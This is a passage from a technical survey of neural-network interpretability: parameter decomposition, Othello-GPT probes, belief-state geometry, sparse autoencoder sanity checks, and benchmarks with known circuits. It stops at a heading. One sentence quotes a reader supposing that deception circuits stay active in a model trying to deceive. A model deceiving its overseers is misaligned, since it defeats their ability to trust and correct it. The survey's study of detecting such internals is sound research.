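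The output should be stable under every permitted combination of strengths, not only when all the unimportant parts are absent. Without this requirement, someone could invent a separate component for each training example and choose it to reproduce the right output. The result would fit perfectly and would be a lookup table that says nothing about the network's algorithm. Under the stricter rule, if the components in S1 explain the output on x1 and those in S2 explain it on x2, then

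f(x1 | S1) ≈ f(x1 | S1 ∪ S2)

and likewise for x2. Explanations of single inputs can then combine into an explanation of many. Since nobody can test every combination, Bushnaq and colleagues use random strengths together with an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging ones.

The rotated layer's matrix, which copies x1 and x2, can be split into one part that copies x1 and another that copies x2, or into two parts that copy the inputs along the rotated directions, (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). If only one input is non-zero at a time, each example requires only one part of the split by inputs but both parts of the rotated split. For the input (1, 0), for example, the rotated parts contribute 0.8 and 1.2 to y, so removing either changes the output. Minimality therefore favours the split by inputs. If every example instead lay along one of the rotated directions,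 minimality would favour the rotated split, even though the weights would be the same.

Parameter decomposition therefore appears to still depend on data. Its advantage is that a part must affect the output to count as important, so a pattern in the data that the network ignores would not qualify.

### Results and limits of the latest decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed 24 of its weight matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters. They left out the matrices that convert words to activations and back. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 were in use at the end of training. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, had some importance at a given position in a text.

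The original model's prediction error (cross-entropy) was 2.71. It was 2.72 with all the subcomponents at full strength and no remainder, and 2.94 with only those of non-zero importance. The original model had reached 2.94 after 11.8% of its training computation. The small set of "necessary" subcomponents therefore reproduces much of the model's behaviour but lacks a good deal of what the model learned late in training.

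Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the method with transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation with a sparse model of a different form. When each method was trained on its usual objective, parameter decomposition predicted text better at a given level of sparsity. This advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objective, although the transcoders adapted more narrowly to their training objective.

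The subcomponents give researchers some control over the model. Bushnaq and colleagues altered the model's predictions of emoticons by changing the output direction of one subcomponent. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* reports that tuning one number, the strength of a component, can destroy a model's ability to predict German text. These edits show that the parts affect behaviour, but parts from a different decomposition might do so as well.

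The adversary exposes a more serious weakness. It may weaken only subcomponents that the method has marked as less than fully important, so a faithful decomposition should change little. The damage grows quickly as the search continues:

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model's predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

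A divergence of zero would mean identical predictions. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but do not think complete robustness is the right goal, because a strong enough adversary can add up faint noise from many inactive parts and reject a decomposition that most people would accept. They do not know how much robustness is enough for explanations of single inputs to combine, and suggest asking which combinations researchers are likely to use in practice.

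In an accompanying post, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the developers describe the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. One reader questioned its reliance on parts that matter for only a few words, and suggested that the circuits behind deception might be active much of the time in a model that was trying to deceive.

Splitting up the weights also does not explain the computation, because the parts interact through non-linear operations, and Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study those interactions. Simplicity is hard to define too. Each subcomponent reads from one direction and writes to one direction, but some seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative. The penalty on frequent importance is meant to separate such cases, but Bushnaq and colleagues are not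 confident that it is the best choice. They also caution that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. In a footnote, they write that one would first have to accept on philosophical grounds that a large network has "ground truth" mechanisms at all.

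## Experiments where the world's factors are known

When the factors z are unknown, nobody can check whether a method has recovered them. Some researchers therefore generate the data themselves, run a network on it and compare the activations with the factors they chose. The recovery theorems concern an observer without labels, but most of these experiments use the known factors as labels to test how easily a probe can read each one.

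### A board behind a list of moves

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. Othello-GPT is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and has eight layers, with 512 activations per layer for each move. Its training data name only the squares played, without the rules or any picture of the board.

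The world latents are the successive board positions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a list of moves and the rules together determine the board at each step. The boards also determine the moves, because each new board shows which square was just filled. A short program that encodes the rules can therefore compute z from x. The open question is whether training on moves alone produces activations from which a simple probe can read the board.

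Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games and another on a much smaller set of championship games. On unseen games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games and 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded all games that began with one specific opening move out of the four possible.

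They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The ranges below cover all eight layers. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Othello-GPT | Linear probe error | Non-linear probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

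The trained layers must do most of the computation that recovers the board from the moves. A non-linear probe could in principle do this computation by itself, but the same kind of probe is wrong about a quarter of the time on a network with random weights.

To test whether the network's output depends on this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output was a board with one square changed. They repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also take in information from before the edit. They then compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board, and counted the wrong and missing ones. The average was 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. The averages were 0.06 and 2.59 on boards that no legal game can reach, which are a harder test because the training data had no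 examples of them.

### Whose disc it is

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the high linear error for Othello-GPT depended on how the squares were labelled. When they relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. The earlier error had suggested that the model stores the board in a non-linear form.

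The reason is again that a linear probe can't compute XOR. A disc is black if it is "mine" when Black is to move or "yours" when White is, so its colour is the XOR of two facts that a layer can store separately, whose disc it is and whose turn it is. The old score of 75% fits this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty in Li and colleagues' data, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the other colours would be right about 76% of the time.

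The two labellings are equivalent for the world question, because either can be converted into the other once we know whose turn it is, but they differ in how easily later layers can use them. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the labels a person finds natural may not suit the network, and warn against "projecting our preconceptions".

Linear directions also allow simpler edits. Nanda and colleagues changed a square by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations at every layer. Changing a disc's owner led to 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without an edit, and erasing a disc led to 0.02, compared with 2.73. The edit worked only when it covered enough layers, perhaps because later layers can restore the original board from information that the edit missed.

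Other networks give similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe works even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching internal features to the board without supervision, and high similarity between the features of different models. This is stronger evidence on the world question than a probe on one network, because the factor can be read from networks of several designs and the matching did not rely on labels.

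### Several ways to compute one board

Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't work out the board by updating it after each move, as a person probably would, because a transformer would need a layer for every move, up to 60. It must compute the board another way, and several are possible.

Two programs can find the owner of a disc in different ways. One counts the flips since the disc was placed. Each flip transfers the disc to the other player, so an even count means it belongs to the player who placed it. The other program finds the last move that placed or flipped the disc, since the disc belongs to whoever made that move. Both programs produce the same board after every legal game, but the first uses a count as its internal variable and the second uses the number of a move. Neither reading nor editing the finished board can distinguish them, because both pass the same board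 to the step that predicts moves.

Nanda and colleagues found some hints about the computation the model actually performs. Some attention heads, which carry information between positions in a transformer, take information only from the current player's moves or only from the opponent's. A linear probe can also identify the squares that have just flipped, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of up to 97%. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those squares, so that the disc should count as unflipped, led to 0.49 errors per position, compared with 1.69 without the edit. The output therefore depends on variables for both the board and its latest change.

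Much of the computation may consist of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes an example that Lin and colleagues found in 2024, neuron 421 in layer 1. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, this neuron shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The update is correct if A4 trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the rule doesn't depend on who owned those discs, and if A4 flipped discs only along a different line, other neurons would have to outweigh this one.

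*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* fits decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, to predict each neuron's activity from the true board. A good fit means that the neuron's activity follows a rule about the game, but not that the model's output depends on the neuron. The paper cites work from 2024 that did test this dependence by intervening on neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect the patterns making a particular move legal. The interventions showed that those neurons were responsible for predicting legal moves along these patterns.

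The claim that the network uses local rules and the claim that it computes the board and then finds the legal moves are compatible if the local rules are how it computes the board. They conflict if "computes the board" means applying the exact rules of Othello, because a collection of approximate rules should fail on positions where too many of them are wrong. Evidence for local rules also can't exclude a compact algorithm that runs alongside them.

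The order of the two steps is also uncertain. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the first layer where their probes read the whole board correctly. This became more common towards the end of the game, and it still happened when the probes only had to be correct on the squares that determine which moves are legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to find them. But editing the board representation still worked in this phase, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. The network may therefore use both the board and a shortcut, in which case no single sequence of steps would describe it.

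### When the past does not determine the state

In Othello, the moves determine the whole board, but in most processes, past observations leave some doubt about the current state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied transformers trained on sequences generated by hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step.

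Their simplest example emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. The hidden state is the position in this cycle. An observer who starts at an unknown point can only assign probabilities to the three positions. Together, these probabilities are called a belief state:

| Symbols seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
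|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Write the probabilities as a row vector η. For each symbol x, let T(x) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After the observer sees x, the new belief state is

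η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

For example, a first symbol of 1 could be the fixed 1, with probability 1/3, or the random bit, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each by their total, 1/2, gives 2/3 and 1/3, as in the second row.

By the information bound, a transformer's activations can't contain more information about the hidden state z than the symbols it has received. The belief state, a probability distribution over z, already contains all the information the symbols carry about z, so no layer can provide more than that. After the symbols 1, 0, for example, no probe on any network can do better than guess between two positions.

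Training rewards only predictions of the next symbol, and three rows of the table give the same prediction, 1/2. But after 0, 1 the second symbol ahead is certain to be 0, while after 1, 0 it is 0 a quarter of the time. Shai and colleagues argue that a network that merged these cases would lack information it needs for later predictions, so good predictors should keep them distinct.

### A fractal in the activations

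Their main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Its belief states are points in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. Together, these points form a fractal, which gives the theory a detailed shape to predict.

Shai and colleagues computed the exact belief state b for every possible input and recorded the activations a in the final layer, 64 numbers per position. They then used linear regression to find a matrix W and a vector c for which

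b ≈ Wa + c

The predicted points reproduced the fractal. The fit improved during training, and it held on 80% of the inputs when they used the other 20% to find W and c. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of projecting 64 dimensions onto a plane.

A second process generates two random bits and then their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. No single layer represented these states well, but the combined activations of all layers did. Distances between points in this representation closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95). They were only loosely related to distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31), so the network keeps information that it does not need for predicting the next symbol.

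These results answer the world question about as well as past observations allow, but even here the hidden states aren't unique. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process, and they expect networks to represent the states of a minimal one. The regression alone can't confirm that the model is minimal. Suppose we split one of the three states into two identical copies that the process is equally likely to enter. The belief in each copy is always half the belief in the original. Because halving is linear, the regression would fit the four-state model as well as the three-state one.

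### Computing a belief state

The geometry also doesn't determine which algorithm the network uses. The belief state after three symbols depends on the product ηT(x1)T(x2)T(x3). One program can multiply from left to right, which gives a belief state at every step. Another can multiply T(x2) and T(x3) first, which gives a matrix describing the effect of those two symbols on any starting belief. Both programs end at the same point in the triangle, but their intermediate variables differ.

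Shai and colleagues did not test how their networks update beliefs, and write that they have established only that the networks represent belief states. Two of their other findings weaken any inference from the geometry to the algorithm. Recurrent networks, which process symbols one at a time, show the same geometry as transformers. They also report that a transformer built by hand solves the XOR process perfectly without representing the process's belief states linearly, so the linear geometry found in trained networks is not required for good prediction.

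*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses the missing computation by interpreting attention as moving information within the space of belief states to build the final geometry. The intermediate steps would then depend on the architecture, although the final geometry is the same for every architecture.

The theory also covers Othello. In a game where everyone sees the whole board, the position determines the probabilities of all future moves, so belief states correspond to boards. However, the experiments used three to five hidden states, while a realistic process would have more states than a layer has dimensions. Networks would then have to compress the belief states, and researchers couldn't compute the true ones for comparison.

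### Sentences with four known concepts

The experiments so far trained a new network on each process. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, instead gave artificial sentences to two existing language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated the sentences from a grammar and labelled each with four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
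- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

They could also make concepts occur together, for instance by including more science sentences with positive sentiment. They compared linear probes, which use the labels, with several kinds of SAE, which mostly don't. A probe trained for one concept value detected that value but performed at chance on the other concepts, which supports the assumption that the models represent the concepts linearly.

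One measure is the average correlation between each concept and the SAE entry most correlated with it. Probes scored higher than SAEs on this measure at correlations between concepts of up to 0.9. Among the SAEs, those trained on the differences between pairs of sentences scored highest or close to it, and their scores did not drop much even when two concepts always occurred together. This agrees with a theorem that the concepts are identifiable when changes between inputs are sparse.

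More detailed measures showed that most entries were informative about only one concept, but information about each concept was spread over many entries. A probe usually needed about ten entries to reach its best accuracy. The SAEs had therefore recovered the concepts up to a linear transformation, without isolating each concept in a single entry.

Mueller and colleagues then asked whether they could change one concept without changing the others. They set the best entry for a concept value to five times its largest value in training, and used probes on the final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value. For the entry belonging to value i,

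selectivity = |change in i| / sum of |change in j|

where j ranges over all the values of the other three concepts. Independence compares the same effect on i with the effects on i of changing the other concepts' entries. Both ratios can exceed 1. Their averages when the concepts were only weakly correlated were:

| SAE | Pythia-70M, independence | Pythia-70M, selectivity | Gemma-2-2B, independence | Gemma-2-2B, selectivity |
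|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Trained on differences | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. They are spread over as many as nine concept values, so the average side effect is still smaller than the intended one. Some concepts were much easier to isolate than these averages suggest. But Mueller and colleagues had expected high selectivity based on the earlier measures, and thought that if edits failed, it would be because they had too little effect on their targets.

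Changing two entries together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1), so the side effects didn't come from interactions between entries. Effects can add up like this even when selectivity is poor. If one entry raises the log-odds of past tense by 2 and of positive sentiment by 1, and another raises those of positive sentiment by 3, changing both raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 4, even though the first entry affects two concepts.

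So isolating a concept in the activations did not generally allow independent intervention on it. The models may still have separate variables for these concepts, because this result has two other possible explanations. Setting an entry to five times its usual maximum may push the activations outside their normal range. Also, the entry that best detects a concept in the input need not be the one that controls it in the output, and Mueller and colleagues cite a study that found almost no overlap between these two kinds of entries.

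### When the true dictionary is known

SAEs can be tested more directly on artificial activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector by adding about 20 of them with random positive weights. They trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

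When every direction was equally common, the Top-K SAE recovered 99.9% of them, and the other three kinds recovered almost none. One of those three closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions, although its reconstructions explained about two thirds of the variance in the activations.

One hundred random directions in 100 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so the spark is 101, well above twice the usual number of active entries. The sparse dictionary theorem then implies that the data determine the dictionary, so the failures come from how the three SAEs were trained. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real networks, Top-K recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. Explained variance was 0.71 for all four, so it did not distinguish the best dictionary from the worst.

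### Random labels and random weights

A probe or an SAE can score well because of the method, the input or what the network learned. Researchers separate these causes by randomizing one part of the experiment.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which each word gets a random label, the same wherever it occurs, and a probe learns to predict that label from the network's activations. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word goes with which label. If a probe does much better on parts of speech than on random labels, memorisation is unlikely to explain its success. The shuffled belief states served a similar purpose.

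This control doesn't show that training produced the information, since even random layers preserve much of their input. Testing that requires a network with random weights. Probes on the random Othello-GPT had errors of 25–29%, far below the 47% for always guessing "empty", because some information about the moves survived. Compared with this baseline, linear probes for black and white did only slightly better on the trained network, while non-linear probes did much better. Baselines also depend on details of the set-up. Nanda and colleagues report only about 35% accuracy for linear probes on a random network, lower than always guessing "empty" would give in Li and colleagues' data, so the two papers' baselines aren't comparable.

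In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Another language model then wrote an explanation of each sampled entry and used it to pick out the words on which the entry was active. In many settings, the explanations worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The explanations worked no better than chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each word in the trained network's input with new random noise every time it appeared.

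Separating the two identifiability questions helps explain this result. Suppose the representation of the input is already a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz. A random matrix M turns it into Mx = (MD)z, which has the same sparse latents and a different dictionary. If M is invertible, it preserves the spark, so the theorem guarantees recovery after the random layer exactly when it did before. An SAE can therefore recover real structure in the language from a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues propose this explanation and a second one, that random networks make their inputs sparser, and leave open which matters more. As with alignment maps on untrained networks, the score is not evidence that the network has learned an algorithm.

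Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised the dictionary instead. They froze some parts of the SAE at random values, or kept its directions close to their random starting points, and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. So even successfully editing a model's behaviour with an SAE doesn't show that the SAE has found a special set of directions.

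Neither study implies that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. Heap and colleagues reject that conclusion, and one of their measures distinguished trained networks from random ones. Entries in the later layers of trained networks were active on a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract features, while entries in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. The gap in explanation scores between trained and random networks was also clearer in the smallest models than in the largest.

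The data also matters. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random transformers. Heap and colleagues suggest that in language, rare words often stand for distinct concepts, so the sparse structure of the input is already meaningful. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare, and the input has no comparable structure for a random network to pass on.

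## Experiments where the network's program is known or every explanation can be listed

To check an account of a network's computation, researchers need either a network small enough that they can test every candidate explanation or one built to run a program they chose. Knowing the factors behind the data does not tell them which program a network runs.

### Every explanation of a small network

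Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute logic gates such as XOR. Each network had two inputs, set to 0 or 1, sometimes with a little random noise added. These inputs are the only factors behind the data, so z = x, and the experimenters know both. Any remaining ambiguity is therefore only about the network's internal variables.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they searched it in two ways. The circuit-first search first runs every possible subset of the neurons and connections as its own network. A subset that computes XOR without error counts as a perfect circuit. The search then interprets each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate, by setting a threshold that turns the neuron's activation into 0 or 1 and finding a gate that produces the same value from the neurons feeding into it.

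The algorithm-first search begins with a logical formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both". It looks for neurons that could hold the formula's intermediate values and tests them with interchange interventions. A mapping from the formula to the neurons is perfect if its IIA is 1. To avoid counting variants, Méloux and colleagues kept only minimal mappings, excluding any mapping contained in another.

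The network had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, with some for each formula. By these criteria, neither the algorithm nor its location is unique.

### What the totals count

Méloux and colleagues treat any difference in algorithm or location as a conflict, so the totals depend on how finely one distinguishes algorithms. Readers can examine this in an appendix on another XOR network of the same size. That network has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and the appendix lists all 24 interpretations of one of the sparser circuits.

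Many of the 24 differ only in cases that never arise. In several of them, the two neurons in the last hidden layer, here called P and Q, take these values:

| Inputs on | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In one interpretation the output is "not P", and in another it is "Q and not P". They agree in every row and differ only when P and Q are both 0, which no input produces. An experimenter could create that state by taking P from an input with one bit on and Q from the input with both on, and the output would then rule out one of the two interpretations. The circuit-first search includes no such test, so every assignment of values to neurons appears four times in the list, and the 24 interpretations contain only six different assignments.

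These six use the same neurons and differ only in their thresholds. For example, one neuron in the first hidden layer has separate ranges of activation for neither input on, one on and both on. A single threshold has to merge two of these ranges, so the neuron becomes either "not both" or "neither". If the neuron could hold a count, as in the two-switch network, this choice would be unnecessary. Some of the multiplicity thus comes from requiring every variable to be binary.

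The algorithm-first search is stricter because it uses interventions. It covered 56 formulas for XOR, and four of them fit this network, with 12 minimal mappings in total. One formula requires "A or B" and "not both". Another negates "both" or "neither". Their mappings use the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped, so they seem to be two ways of writing one explanation. The other two formulas are related in the same way.

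Merging the pairs leaves six mappings. Four of them belong to a formula that computes XOR and then combines it with OR again, which doesn't change the result. The other two belong to the shorter formula and differ in which of two neurons holds OR.

Loose criteria therefore account for much of the total, but a stricter count still leaves more than one explanation in this network. Sparsity doesn't distinguish between the last two mappings, because each uses two neurons. Méloux and colleagues also report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

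Some of these disagreements may be about wording. Two neurons can both play the role of OR, so accounts that place it in different neurons conflict only if each is meant to give the sole location. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task, which presupposes that there is only one.

### Larger networks and more tasks

When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds, because that search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. The number of possible sets of connections grows even faster, from about a thousand to about a trillion. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly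 one circuit interpretation.

Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though there was no significant change beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected a reduction because a network that computes more gates should use its neurons more efficiently. Noise in the training inputs lowered the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. It made no significant difference to the algorithm-first counts. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

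The input frequencies determined whether an observer could recover the two switches. In this experiment, changing those frequencies during training did not significantly affect the algorithm-first counts, but networks trained on unbalanced inputs had a larger number of perfect circuits.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and an output. They searched the small final part and found 3,209 valid circuits. They infer that the whole network has at least as many, provided its first part contains a valid circuit. This condition seems easy to meet, since the complete first part reproduces its own output. The experiment shows that alternative circuits also occur in a network trained on real images, but the part the researchers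 searched was no larger than the networks trained on logic gates.

One response to these results is to accept several explanations as long as each helps predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues liken this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions posit different entities but make identical predictions. For researchers who want a unique explanation, they suggest stricter criteria from causal abstraction, under which an explanation must also justify what it omits.

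### Compiling a program into weights

Researchers can also begin with a program and construct a network that runs it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs written in the language RASP into the weights of a transformer. RASP's operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some act on each position of a sequence separately, as feed-forward layers do, and others combine information from several positions, as attention does.

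One of their programs reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. It first sets a variable, is_x, to 1 for every x and 0 for every other letter, then averages is_x over the positions so far. For the string "xacx", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

The compiler gives each variable its own directions in activation space throughout the network, at right angles to those of all other variables. It then assembles the weights from a library of hand-built components. The compiled network for this program has 14 activations per position: 12 for the input, one for is_x and one for the result. Researchers can compare any proposed explanation with these labels.

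Compiled networks look very different from trained ones, and most of their weights are zero. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues used a learned matrix to compress the activations into fewer dimensions. They kept the other weights fixed and penalised differences from the original network in the output and in each layer. The letter-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

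After compression, a network compiled to sort numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction. The discrepancy came from the variable for each number's target position. The compiled network has a separate activation for every possible position, whereas the compressed network seems to store the position as a single number. The compressed network may still represent the program's variable in a new format, but the compiler's labels no longer describe the network exactly.

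### Training a network to follow a program

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used interchange intervention training to make new transformers follow compiled ones. They assigned each component of the compiled network to an attention head or feed-forward layer in the new network. During training, they performed matching interchange interventions on both networks and penalised differences between their outputs.

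The method has a gap because it never intervenes on the unassigned parts. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. For instance, the nodes could be

n1 = 3x, n2 = x, n3 = −x

with the output n1 + n2 + n3 + 2. On ordinary inputs n2 and n3 cancel, and every interchange on n1 gives the result that the program predicts. But if x is 1 and an experimenter replaces n2 with its value for x = 5, the output rises by 4. A node outside the circuit then affects the output, even though the program passes every test on its own variable.

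Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strict version of the training, which also intervenes on unassigned nodes and penalises any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of test gave perfect scores on validation data. In these networks, nodes outside the circuit had little effect on the output, but in networks trained without the strict tests, some had large effects.

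The result also held when they replaced a node's activations with their average, but not when they set the activations to zero. They write that the circuits may be "not entirely true", though they also note the widespread view that zeroing is unreliable. One likely explanation is that strict training allows a node outside the circuit to add a constant to the output, which remains when the node is replaced with its average but is lost when it is zeroed.

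The full collection has 86 networks. One follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, and the other 85 follow compiled programs. Of these programs, 59 come from *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024), a set of 121 programs and their compiled weights. GPT-4-turbo correctly wrote only 57 of 101 test programs, so people had to write the rest.

Training can also fail to give a network the intended program. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 programs to the collection using strict training. For 21 of them, the trained transformer did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and another took too long to compile, which left eight. Such collections may therefore favour programs that small transformers learn easily.

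### Recovering the intended circuit

Gupta and colleagues used their 16 main networks to compare five methods of finding circuits. They scored each method on how well it separated the connections in the intended circuit from the network's other connections. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, scored significantly higher than three of the other four methods. It was statistically indistinguishable from the fourth, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of interventions.

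The clearest difference was between ACDC and subnetwork probing, which learns a mask that selects parts of the network. A randomly drawn ACDC score is higher than a randomly drawn subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits people had found by hand, showed no significant difference. Known circuits can therefore reveal differences between methods that are hard to see without a ground truth.

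The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues built the networks. They found that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had been trained to perfect scores, and this could explain why two of the gradient-based methods did poorly. Gupta and colleagues regard the collection as a worst-case test, arguing that methods that fail on it will not give faithful results in the largest models. That argument is weaker for a method that fails because of unusual gradients. Success is also limited evidence. Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar", and each network in this collection is very small and runs only one algorithm.

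### Rivals to the intended program

A high score means that a method has found the circuit the network's builders intended. It doesn't rule out other explanations, because the benchmark compares the method's answer with only one program. Strict training makes the intended program pass the interchange tests, but no step in it makes other programs fail them.

The sorting program, for example, finds a number's target position by counting how many numbers in the list are smaller. Another program could count the larger numbers and subtract that count from one less than the length of the list. If all the numbers are different, both programs give the same position, so interchanges on the target-position variable can't distinguish them. Researchers could tell which program the compiled network uses by checking which numbers its attention head selects. A network trained to imitate the compiled one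 on lists of equal length could count either way and still pass the interchange tests.

If alignment maps are unrestricted and the network meets the assumptions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, every other algorithm for the task is also a rival explanation. In these experiments, one program is the right answer because of how researchers made the network, but the history of an ordinary trained network doesn't single out a program in this way.

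### Comparing networks without interpreting them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without first stating what that interpretation is. They call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation describes the network correctly under some permitted matching of variables. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

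This definition would merge some of the rival explanations of the small XOR network. If the permitted matchings can swap 0 and 1, two formulas that differ only in those labels describe the same networks. If they can also place OR in either of two neurons, explanations that differ only in its location merge too.

To allow for degrees of equivalence, Sun and Toneva measure the distance between the two sets of implementations, I1 and I2:

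d(A1, A2) = Hausdorff distance between I1 and I2

Here A1 and A2 are the interpretations. The Hausdorff distance is the farthest that any member of one set is from the other set.

The definition needs a fixed level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that without one, any two networks with the same outputs would count as equivalent. Each network has a trivial description consisting only of its input and output, and two such networks share this description.

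### Measuring congruity

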